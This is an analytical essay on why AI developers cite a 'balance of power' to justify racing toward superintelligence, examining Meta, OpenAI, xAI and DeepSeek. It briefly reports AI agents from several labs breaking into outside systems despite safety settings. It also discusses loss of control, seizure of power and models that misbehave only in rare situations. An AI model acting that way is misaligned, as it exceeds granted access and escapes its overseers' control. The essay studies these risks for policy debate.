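# Building superintelligence as a counterweight: why developers try to catch up with the leading AI powers, and what that does to safety

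## The counterweight argument and the developers who make it

Several of the companies and governments that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) say they do so because a stronger company or country would otherwise have it to itself. This counterweight argument appeals most to followers, meaning developers or countries that are trying to catch up. Leaders make a similar argument, that they must stay ahead because someone worse would otherwise take their place.

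Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set out the counterweight argument at length in an essay published on 10 August 2026, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that no single AI system could be good for everyone, because people want incompatible things and any one system would have to favour some of them. Safety therefore has to come from a balance of power, in which many people and businesses direct their own systems and several laboratories build models with different values that can check one another. For example, if only one person in a court case had a superhumanly good AI lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage even when in the wrong, but if everybody had one, he thinks courts would work better than they do now. On this view, the most dangerous course is for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them to themselves. He adds that most other laboratories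 build for companies and governments, so power will shift towards institutions unless Meta is among the leaders. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said he was more worried about centralization than about any of the specific risks that others raise.

Zuckerberg's subject is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Many developers say they are aiming for a nearer goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans across most intellectual work. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors that his company puts AGI ahead of profit, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. Neither term has a strict definition, but the difference matters because a machine that merely matches human workers gives its owner roughly as many extra workers as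 the owner's chips can run, while one that far exceeds them might give its owner an advantage that no number of rival workers could offset.

### Four premises

Stated in full, the argument has four premises, and each can fail separately.

1. Inevitability: someone will build very advanced AI whether or not this developer does.
2. Monopoly: whoever holds it alone gains lasting power over everyone else.
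3. Balance: a second holder reduces that danger by more than an extra racer adds to the danger of an accident.
4. Catch-up: a developer that is behind can draw level in time.

Some developers support the counterweight argument by claiming that advanced AI is inevitable. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI later that year, wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, according to an email printed by Tom's Hardware. Zuckerberg has written in the Wall Street Journal that the defining question is who will have access to superintelligence, not whether it will exist, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*. This is hard to reconcile with what his chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has written since. In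 November 2026 Wang wrote that superintelligence was arriving but called the belief in its inevitability "lazy thinking", according to Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026). He repeated that the path is not inevitable in a follow-up post, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

The premise is a claim about what rivals would do, and when, if this one developer abstained. If abstaining delays superintelligence by two years, it makes a difference even if somebody eventually builds it. The reasoning is also circular, because each laboratory that enters on the grounds that others will build gives the next laboratory more evidence that others will build. Governments could break this circle in a way that no single developer can. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk,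 answered Zuckerberg's essay in Fortune (2026) by calling on governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development.

The monopoly premise usually rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems. Without it, developers compete for compute, the chips and computing time that they use to train and run models. In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg supposes that a self-improving system might learn to draw 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt, so that its owner could outweigh everyone else with a fraction of the world's compute. A developer that has a share *s* of the world's compute, and draws *m* times as much intelligence from it as others would, outweighs all the others combined when *ms* > 1 − *s*, or *s* > 1/(*m* + 1). If *m* is 100, the developer needs about 1 per cent of the world's compute.

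That result holds only while nobody copies the improvement, and in the same essay Zuckerberg writes that rivals copy and absorb innovations within months. If they continue to do so, a monopoly would be brief and there would be less need for a counterweight, unless the holder could do something irreversible in those months. If they can no longer do so, a follower cannot catch up. The argument therefore works best if followers can still catch up today but a leader's advantage will later become permanent. *America versus China*, an opinion piece in Mint, objects more bluntly that capability does not confer power, because humans still determine what an AI system may decide. This is a fair description of a system under firm control, but the monopoly premise is mostly about the humans who own the system, and the objection is less reassuring about them.

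The balance premise is a comparison of two risks. Suppose a new entrant lowers the probability of a lasting monopoly by *x* and raises the probability of an accident, such as developers losing control of their own systems, by *y*. If the accident would be *k* times as bad as the monopoly, the entrant does more good than harm only when *x* is greater than *ky*. If *k* is 5, an entrant that raises the risk of an accident by one percentage point must lower the risk of monopoly by more than five. Zuckerberg gives no figures for either risk. *x* probably also shrinks with each newcomer, because the second developer to have superintelligence already ends the monopoly. A sixth would change little, but it may add as much pressure to hurry as the second did.

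Zuckerberg writes that once AI systems can improve themselves, any laboratory that does not let its system direct substantial compute to the task will fall behind. He proposes that laboratories build enough compute to stay competitive in self-improvement while still devoting the significant majority of it to people's own goals. Platformer, a technology newsletter, objected that he had redefined AI safety as a question of who holds power, when the pressing question is whether anyone can control the systems at all. The objection has force, because competing laboratories may restrain each other's owners but do much less about a fault they share, such as models that pursue aims their developers never intended. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI credited competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power, and also asked for shared safety standards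 so that the more cautious developers do not lose ground.

Altman's 2015 email makes a rather different claim, that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop advanced AI first. If that developer wins by a wide enough margin, it becomes the new sole holder, and everything depends on its being a better one. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", Tom's Hardware reported. A rival that beat DeepMind decisively could create one too. A developer who wants a balance only needs to stay close to the leader, while one who wants to replace the leader has to win and give others some reason to trust it.

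Developers trying to catch up have some advantages. They can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They can also build on open weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model that some developers publish so that anyone with enough compute can run or modify the model. Export controls make catching up harder. These are government limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to another country, and the United States applies them to China. According to The Standard, Liang told his investors that the gap between China and the United States is due more to resources, above all compute, than to know-how. American models remain only months ahead at the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time.

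Followers may not be able to stay only months behind. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Adam Segal considers a future in which developing models still takes colossal amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and AI systems also speed up their own improvement. Middle powers, meaning countries other than the United States and China with significant AI talent, money or supply-chain roles, would then never catch up. Zuckerberg wants to protect distillation, which helps followers most, and to keep the export controls that slow Chinese laboratories. Both requests suit Meta, which trails other American developers but is based in a leading country.

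### How AI capability would become influence

The monopoly premise depends on better AI giving its holder power over others. This could happen in four main ways, some better established than others.

The economic argument is that better AI raises output, which provides money for research, subsidies and armed forces. Zuckerberg expects that a business with sole use of superintelligence would outcompete all others. In FedScoop's *The next 24 months in AI could shape the next 100 years*, the head of the American Edge Project, a group that wants the United States to win the AI race, similarly forecast that a China with superintelligence would outmanoeuvre American firms in innovation, finance and logistics. The evidence so far is mostly about spending, which shows little about what a country gains from AI. Segal puts American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, against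 roughly $3.3 billion of federal money for non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year.

Some evidence also suggests that much of the gain from AI doesn't require the best model. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, cites data from the measurement platform Larridin indicating that Chinese models can handle about 75 per cent of the engineering tasks it tracks, at around a fifth of the cost of American ones. If that pattern holds in other kinds of work, countries will gain more from using AI widely than from owning the most advanced models, as the middle powers hope. However, American models keep their advantage on the most complex tasks, which are the ones that matter for forecasts about superintelligence.

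Military and cyber uses of AI are already visible. Segal writes that the American armed forces used Claude, Anthropic's model, to support operations in Iran, even as the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kumari counts this among the incidents that show the need for stronger safeguards. Neither case amounts to lasting dominance. Segal suggests that a laboratory with superintelligence could create new weapons and seize power, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, warned Congress that a Chinese superintelligence would change the distribution of power in ways nobody can predict. Both are forecasts, and an unpredictable change, though worrying, gives little support to the claim that the first holder of superintelligence would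 remain dominant.

Some of the dependence on one supplier can already be seen. By Segal's figures, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15 per cent (GPUs are the chips on which developers train and run most models). Government export controls already limit access to such chips. Segal warns that companies could go further and cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a quarrel over taxes or content moderation, but he names no case in which a company has done so. China may also restrict access to its open models, according to media reports noted by a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion of Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech on AI. A country that had already downloaded the weights would keep them, but it would still depend on the supplier for the next model.

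The remaining route is control over standards and access, where attempts are obvious but results are harder to find. According to Fortune figures cited in Kumari, Chinese open models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face last year, a larger share than American ones, and companies such as Airbnb and Siemens have experimented with Chinese models. The downloads are evidence that the models have spread widely, but not yet that Beijing has any say over the firms downloading them.

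Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want laboratories to agree on limits on how intelligent superintelligence can be. OpenAI recommends perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the most promising measure, alongside other evaluations. If other developers and governments accepted this, a leading company would have chosen the measure used to decide who may proceed.

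### Telling a motive from a justification

People who make the counterweight argument usually have other reasons to build AI, most obviously profit. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* treats the Meta essay as serving Meta's interests, and several of the essay's requests, including easier data-centre construction and fewer restrictions on training data, would help the company. Advocates of caution face similar suspicion. Mint cites analysts at the research firm PitchBook who regard the safety appeals of OpenAI and Anthropic as market tactics. Developers can also attract money without a product. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by The Economist of 29 research-first laboratories that together raised $23 billion, though fewer than 35 per cent of them had released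 a commercial offering.

From outside, a developer driven by scientific ambition can look much like one trying to build a counterweight. When ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* presented an interview with Liang, before his company was famous, DeepSeek had no consumer applications and had raised no outside capital, which would be unusual for a firm trying to make money quickly. Developers may also be motivated by prestige or by national policy, which Donald Trump has reduced to the phrase "whoever wins AI wins".

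A developer can be a counterweight without being in front, as long as it stays near the leader. Prestige, however, goes mainly to whoever is first, and so does much of the profit if Zuckerberg is right that even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable. A developer that talks about balance but spends as though only first place counted therefore probably has motives besides balance.

Early and private statements are better evidence of a developer's reasons than public ones. Altman's email to Musk predates OpenAI, its products and its investors, so it is hard to read as a defence of any of them. Emails that OpenAI later published show that in November 2015 he also proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. These emails are good evidence of his reasons in 2015 but weak evidence for later years, because a company can keep a founding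 argument after its reasons have changed.

A developer's sacrifices are also evidence of its motives, if they fit the motive it claims. By Wang's account, Meta delayed the launch of its Muse model for months, but that delay shows concern about accidents. Someone who fears concentrated power would give power away. Zuckerberg has promised some of this. Axios reported that Meta was opening the weights of Muse Glimmer and would open a version of Muse Spark 1.2, and that its independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases. Glimmer is billed as one of the best models of its size, so a harder test is whether Meta also publishes its strongest models, given what Zuckerberg wrote about laboratories that keep theirs.

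How a developer behaves once the danger it named has receded is perhaps the best evidence of its motive. If several laboratories already hold comparable models, a developer that only wanted a counterweight has less reason to hurry and more reason to seek agreements with the others. One that speeds up anyway and names a new rival has probably been using the argument as a pretext. The argument might still be sound, so its premises need checking whatever the motive.

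### The cases

| Who | Against whom | By what means |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, at its founding in 2015 | Google and its laboratory DeepMind | Reaching AGI first, initially as a non-profit |
| xAI, Elon Musk's AI company | OpenAI and Google | Its own frontier models and very large data centres |
| Meta | American laboratories that build for institutions or keep their models closed | Personal AI agents for the public, and some open weights |
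| DeepSeek | Closed American laboratories | Open weights and more efficient use of scarce compute |
| China's government | The United States | National planning, domestic chips, and transfer of civilian AI to the military |
| Mistral, a French developer, and the middle powers | American and Chinese suppliers | Open weights, and local control of models, data centres or chips |
| Anthropic and the American government, as defenders of a lead | China | Export controls and continued development; Anthropic also wants a slower pace within the limits of the lead |

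## OpenAI, xAI and Meta as challengers to a stronger American company

OpenAI's founding in 2015 is the earliest case where private messages show developers making the counterweight argument to each other. Musk's lawsuit against the company made many of these emails public. OpenAI published others in its own defence, presumably choosing ones that helped its case.

### OpenAI against Google

In his email of 25 May 2015, Altman wrote that someone other than Google should develop AI first. In the longer text printed in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he also asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought it could recruit many of the 50 or so best people in the field and pay them as a start-up would, while a non-profit made sure that the technology belonged to the world. A month later, in an email printed in Internal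 Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, he proposed to Musk that they create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment, "the distributed version of the future", which seemed to him the safest. A foundation would own the technology, and a group of five, including both men, would govern it. Under this plan, if OpenAI had won the race to AGI outright, those five people would have decided when and how to share it.

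Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Musk as expecting "really bad news" if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In another of the emails, Altman reported hearing that DeepMind was about to make massive counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI to kill the project. If he had heard correctly, the new competitor was making DeepMind, the leader, compete harder before OpenAI had built anything.

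By 2017 OpenAI's founders had decided they needed far more money than a non-profit could raise, and they began to negotiate over a for-profit company. In September of that year Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to absolute control over AGI. He had told them he did not want such control, but he had also insisted on being chief executive, and they suspected he would keep control once the technology worked. They shared his worry that Demis Hassabis could create a dictatorship, and argued that for the same reason OpenAI should not adopt a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose. They also questioned Altman's motives, asking why he cared so much about the title of chief executive and whether AGI was really his main goal. Musk replied that they could either leave and start something themselves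 or continue with OpenAI as a non-profit.

Sutskever and Brockman asked what the structure would permit, whatever Musk intended at the time. The same question is a good test for any counterweight, because a founder's intentions may change as the technology becomes more valuable, and outsiders can check a company's voting rights much more easily than they can judge its founder's character.

Early in 2018 Musk tried again. He proposed either a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or a merger with Tesla, his car company, and the other founders refused, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). He left the board that year. In an email that OpenAI posted and Fortune (2024) quoted, he wrote, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." As a non-profit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from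 other donors, which together would have covered only a few weeks of the spending he thought it needed.

OpenAI got the money it needed from Microsoft, and so came to depend on one very large company while trying to catch up with Google. In July 2019 it explained that its research required a lot of capital for computing power, and that it preferred to license some of its technology rather than change its focus by building a product (reproduced in Willison, 2026). It nevertheless released a product, ChatGPT, in November 2022, and Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks later.

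### How the lawsuit ended

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) recounts that he had invested $38 million in the company's first years and accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury in Oakland, California, found after about two hours that he had sued too late. The jurors decided that any harm to him had come before the legal cut-off dates, which fell between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim. Fortune (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and said she had been prepared to dismiss the claims on the spot.

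Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). He is right that the court never decided the main issue, which was whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments. Under the verdict form, jurors who found a claim out of time had to skip the questions on that issue, as Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains. Musk asked the judge for a separate final judgment so that he could appeal at once, but when Mondaq published its analysis, some time after 10 August, she had not granted one and he had not filed notice of an appeal.

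In the rest of the case, Musk and xAI allege that OpenAI and Microsoft squeezed out rivals by restricting OpenAI's investors from funding them and through exclusive arrangements over technology and compute. OpenAI has countersued for unfair competition. MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the judge appointed a mediator for these claims in July. In a separate case in Texas, Musk's companies say that the integration of ChatGPT into Apple's software shut out other chatbots, including xAI's Grok. Apple settled in September, and Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) gives 15 March 2027 as the date for OpenAI's trial.

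OpenAI told the Oakland jury that Musk's real motive was to gain an advantage for xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Even if that was his motive, his complaint about the non-profit could still be right. A verdict about deadlines also doesn't show that OpenAI kept its founding promises.

### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's founders knew that a challenger might make a race worse. In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

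OpenAI's Charter sets these conditions: another project must be ahead, share OpenAI's values, care about safety, and have a better than 50 per cent chance of building AGI within about two years. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It does not name anyone outside OpenAI to judge whether a rival has met the conditions.

This clause is hard to reconcile with the counterweight argument. A developer that wants a balance of power should keep competing with whoever is in front, because joining the leader leaves one project holding the technology. By promising to stop competing and join, OpenAI implied that a hurried race was worse than a single holder, if that holder was a good one. But elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI gave itself a reason to race, arguing that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because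 policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient.

There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever used the clause. One reason may be that it has usually seen itself as the leader, with no rival ahead of it to assist. Another may be that it would struggle to confirm that a rival was safety-conscious. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that it was increasingly making consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

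The trigger has also become harder to apply. At the launch of the GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, Brockman welcomed his audience to "the AGI era" and said he personally thought "we're there", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026). If he was right, OpenAI arrived first and the clause has lapsed, since it covers only a rival that gets close before OpenAI does. Tech Trenches doubts that he was right, noting that OpenAI's launch materials left out GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations, which is closer to the Charter's definition than the mathematics and puzzle scores it published. Brockman also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and no one can estimate the probability of achieving AGI in that sense.

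OpenAI's stop-and-assist commitment still formally stands. When the company restructured its for-profit arm in October 2025, it agreed under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) to keep publishing the Charter as the principles that the new company would use. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that scrutinised the restructuring, lists the commitment among the things that survived it. But the memorandum sets out no procedure for deciding when a rival qualifies, so it would be hard to hold OpenAI to the clause. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out a newer list without it. He expects periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is a weaker commitment, because a company can collaborate with a rival and still compete with it. Altman promised to be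 transparent about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not mention the old clause or say why he had left it out.

### From challenger to leader, and the founding of xAI

By 2023 other companies wanted to catch up with OpenAI. Some of its staff had already left to found Anthropic. In March of that year Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, and he incorporated xAI the same month. He told Fox News in April that he would create a third option alongside OpenAI and Google, although he was starting very late. Mollman (2023) described the company as a start-up to compete against OpenAI.

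A person can without contradiction favour a pause for everyone and still build AI if there isn't one. Altman had reasoned in much the same way about Google eight years earlier.

OpenAI's entry probably dispersed power. In 2015 its founders saw one laboratory as the likely winner, and by June 2026 Gonzalez Rogers was doubting Musk's antitrust claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI. Some of that competition came from people who had worked at OpenAI or funded it. But other companies might have challenged Google anyway, and we cannot tell from the emails what would have happened without OpenAI. OpenAI's entry also added a competitor to the race, and Google hurried to respond to its product.

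The case for xAI is weaker. When xAI started, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were already training large models, so a lasting monopoly for any one of them was less likely than it had seemed in 2015. A fifth American developer could reduce that danger only slightly, though xAI could still claim to add one with different values. xAI also does badly on the test that Sutskever and Brockman applied in 2017, because it gave Musk the kind of control they had refused him.

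xAI is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and the two sides do business while they fight in court. In August 2026 OpenAI planned to stop supplying models to the coding tool Cursor, which SpaceX had bought, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. In December it agreed to continue, with stronger protections on how the tool, now called Grok Build, may use its models and their outputs, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). SpaceX owns a developer of frontier models and still wants to offer its customers OpenAI's. So counting the companies that train large models somewhat overstates how widely power has spread.

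Altman still warns about concentrated power but no longer names a particular rival as the threat. In *Our principles* he contrasts a future in which "a small handful of companies" control superintelligence with one in which power is decentralized among people. OpenAI would plainly be one of those companies. In September 2026 he wrote that no single country or laboratory should accumulate outsized power, and that competitive pressure does not justify recklessness, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*.

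Altman later described three possible outcomes for AI to his staff, as first reported in The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. One was an international inspection agency. Another was a joint laboratory in which the main developers would merge or work under one roof, which is close to what the Charter's clause would produce if every developer adopted it. Altman named this outcome after Hassabis, whose supposed ambitions had prompted OpenAI's founding. In the third, a single developer with self-improving AI becomes rich enough to deny everyone else computing power. Altman called that one "terrible", but he also told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*.

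### Meta's attempt to close the gap

Meta used to disperse power by giving its models away. It published the weights of its Llama models from 2023, and in July 2024 Zuckerberg defended the practice partly by arguing that it would stop a few companies from concentrating power. But under the licence, companies with more than 700 million monthly users, including Meta's largest rivals, needed Meta's permission to use the models.

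After Llama 4 met a cool reception in April 2025, Meta began spending heavily to catch up. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed how common such offers were. Meta's capital spending rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025, and in January 2026 it forecast between $115 billion and $135 billion for that year. These totals overstate the cost of catching up, because the same data centres also run Meta's advertising and recommendation systems.

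Meta's hiring shows how an entrant can add pressure without adding much capacity. Few people know how to train frontier models, so most of those Meta hired would have been doing similar work elsewhere. Hiring them spreads expertise among more companies, which helps balance power between them. It also forces their former employers to spend more to keep the staff who remain, as OpenAI's arrival apparently forced DeepMind to do in 2015.

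Meta's releases became less open as its spending grew. In a July 2025 letter that introduced the phrase "personal superintelligence", Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced. The company released Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's unit, in April 2026 without publishing its weights. In his August essay for Meta, Zuckerberg promised to "resume releasing some open source models soon" now that the unit was up and running, and the company released Muse Glimmer, an open model, at about the same time. His wording suggests that the pause had as much to do with rebuilding the laboratory as with any new danger in open weights.

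Whether these means still fit Meta's stated reason depends on what the company wants to distribute. Zuckerberg's main plan is a service that would give everyone a personal agent. The basic version would be free, and people who wanted more computing power would bid for it in a continuous auction, which he says would guarantee the lowest possible price. The agent would have a private mode in which Meta could not see what the user told it. Meta would train each agent to pursue its user's goals rather than the company's, within legal and safety limits.

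That would spread the benefits of superintelligence widely. It would do much less to spread control, because billions of agents running on Meta's computers would still have one supplier. Meta could change the underlying model, raise the price or withdraw the service, and the private mode would not prevent this. But Meta cannot take back a model once people have downloaded its weights. Open releases therefore fit the counterweight argument better than free access does, provided they include Meta's strongest models.

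Zuckerberg writes that he should not be the sole decision-maker on how superintelligence is deployed, and gives this as his reason for letting Meta's independent board have a say over releases. He concedes in the same passage that Meta is "a founder-controlled company". His shares carry a majority of the votes, so he can replace directors who refuse him. OpenAI's structure limits one person's control somewhat better, at least on paper. Its non-profit board appoints the company's directors, a safety committee of the non-profit can halt a release, and the non-profit must give the California Attorney General 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control.

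### Whether more competitors make anyone safer

Zuckerberg answers the charge that Meta is one more racer by arguing that competitors check each other. In cybersecurity, he says, one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, defenders would use it to find and repair the same weaknesses. He adds that Hugging Face relied on widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities during its recent security incident. This is decent evidence that access helps defenders, but it is less clear that the lesson carries over to biology, where finding a dangerous compound does not supply a cure. For biological threats, Zuckerberg himself turns to controls on physical materials and faster approval of treatments. He also admits that there are few precedents for judging how likely such attacks are, and proposes to adjust if harmful examples begin to emerge,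 which is reasonable for small harms but a poor policy for a pandemic.

On losing control of AI itself, he argues that people won't trust agents with sensitive tasks unless the agents serve them faithfully, so if billions of people are using and scrutinizing such agents, developers will have solved alignment. But people can only reject faults they notice. A system that behaves well in ordinary use and badly in rare or high-stakes situations could gain a billion users before they notice the problem. Competition between companies with different owners and stated values doesn't seem to have removed such faults either. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all broken into internal or external systems despite their safety settings, according to Inc. Russia, citing The Information.

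The opposing argument is that each competitor leaves the others less time. Suppose several developers become ready to build superintelligence at independent, random times in the same two-year period. With *n* developers, the average gap between the first and the second is 24/(*n* + 1) months, which is eight months for two developers and four months for five. The leader could spend roughly that long on extra safety work without being overtaken. With five developers instead of two, the first is also ready sooner, after an average of four months rather than eight. Real developers copy each other, which narrows the gap further.

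This calculation applies only to entrants that have a real chance of coming first. A developer that remains years behind barely reduces the time the leader has, but it also does little to check the leader. Meta is spending money to become a serious counterweight, but it cannot easily become one without also becoming a source of pressure.

Zuckerberg partly accepts the point about time. He writes that if American laboratories extend their lead by more than a few months, taking longer to address new risks may lead to safer solutions, but that in other cases a delay of even one month could lose the lead. He is referring to foreign rivals, but the same reasoning applies equally to Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI says that its pause in September 2026 came "at a real competitive cost", and cites this in its case for shared safety standards. In principle, such standards would allow the public to have both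 several competitors and enough time to address new risks.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are trying to create a standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, but have not agreed on key questions, according to Inc. Russia. Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, oppose this kind of regulation because they think it would mainly protect the current leaders from competition. Their concern is reasonable, because three leading developers would be writing rules for companies trying to overtake them. One remedy would be to give outsiders control of the body and apply its rules only above a certain level of capability, which would spare small entrants. Meta would still have to comply, because it intends to be at the frontier.

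## DeepSeek and the case for open models against closed American laboratories

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its strongest models, which Meta has largely stopped doing. Liang Wenfeng founded the company in Hangzhou in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had started with two university classmates. Liang and one of his researchers give different reasons for publishing. Liang expects cheap, open models to defeat any attempt at a monopoly, while the researcher fears that without such models a few American companies will gain one.

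### What Liang told his investors

The fullest account of Liang's reasoning comes from a four-hour online meeting with investors in May 2026. A transcript leaked on 23 July, according to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (2026). Gelonghui, a Chinese financial site, published a long version, warning that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. Sinocism (2026) published a Chinese text, which its compilers say they lightly edited, alongside an English translation by Claude. Liang's exact wording is therefore uncertain.

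Other reporting gives some support to the substance of the leaked comments. Two months before the leak, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that Liang had told investors he would put open-source AGI research ahead of commercialization. People quoted in Fortune (2026) said DeepSeek paused its next funding round after the leak, partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports of his comments.

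Liang said that his first few dozen colleagues had not joined to make money, and that every commercial opportunity so far looked small beside AGI. When DeepSeek's chatbot suddenly became popular in early 2025, the company did not spend heavily to keep the new users. Liang compared such gains to sesame seeds, which a company may pick up on its way to a watermelon but shouldn't stop for. He said the only interest he could not compromise on was keeping his team together, because if nobody left, DeepSeek would reach AGI sooner or later.

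He thinks that no company can monopolize AI. If AI came to account for 20 per cent of the economy and one developer tried to keep 5 per cent of GDP for itself, a rival content with 1 per cent would beat it, and another content with 0.1 per cent would beat that one, until the share was so small that a company could hardly survive on it. He says OpenAI believed from the start that it could have a monopoly, but that American and then Chinese challengers will be willing to take less. In an introduction reprinted by OODA Loop, Fred Gao, who translated the talk into English, summarizes this view of AI as a tide that no single company can own.

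Liang's argument is hard to reconcile with the counterweight argument, because if a monopoly is impossible, nobody needs to prevent one. He could fairly reply that monopolies fail only because companies like his undercut them, but his argument then depends on those companies keeping up. A cheaper product wins customers when it does roughly the same job, so a developer whose model had unmatched abilities would keep its customers without cutting its price. Liang's argument is also about income, but a laboratory could earn a modest share of GDP while holding the only system that can break into any computer network.

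Liang's forecast adds to the difficulty. He expects the next major advance to be continual learning, in which a model keeps learning on the job, as a new employee does in the first two months. After that, he thinks models will develop their own successors. He told an investor, in the Q&A translated by The Low Down, that there would be no critical point but that progress could become non-linear as AI speeds up AI research. In that case, a leader with much more compute might increase its lead, and a promise to charge less would not help its followers catch up.

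### Why he thinks America is ahead

Liang attributes the American lead to compute rather than talent. He thinks it is more or less random which of China's best researchers go abroad. Those who stay get less practice because they have fewer chips for experiments, so he traces even the difference in skill to compute.

In May, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of them newly arrived. Liang estimated that the largest American models activate about 800 billion parameters, or numerical weights, for each token (word fragment) they process. The largest Chinese models activate tens of billions. He said DeepSeek would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 series to train a model on the American scale, not counting compute for research. American developers do not generally publish these figures, so his 800 billion is a guess, though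 probably a well-informed one.

Liang described Anthropic's lead over OpenAI as temporary, but he called the gap in compute between China and the United States very hard to close for now. He said DeepSeek would first try to make the best models it could at the size its resources allowed, then train larger ones as it acquired more chips. In the long run, he expects competing models to differ mainly in cost, timing and user experience, and China to become the largest producer because it will have the most electricity and perhaps the most chips. He doesn't claim that DeepSeek can catch up soon. Its models might still limit what American companies can charge, but he gives little reason to think they would match an American superintelligence when it first appeared.

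In earlier interviews, he put more weight on China's role in science. He told 暗涌Waves in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) that he had set up a separate company because large models had no direct connection with finance, and he presented the work as research. In the 2024 interview translated by ChinaTalk, he argued that China had long built on other countries' inventions and should become a contributor as it grew richer. He also said that closed models gave only temporary protection against competitors. He still holds that view, but by 2026 he was talking more about restraint and affordable prices than about Chinese originality.

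### One researcher's fear of Anthropic

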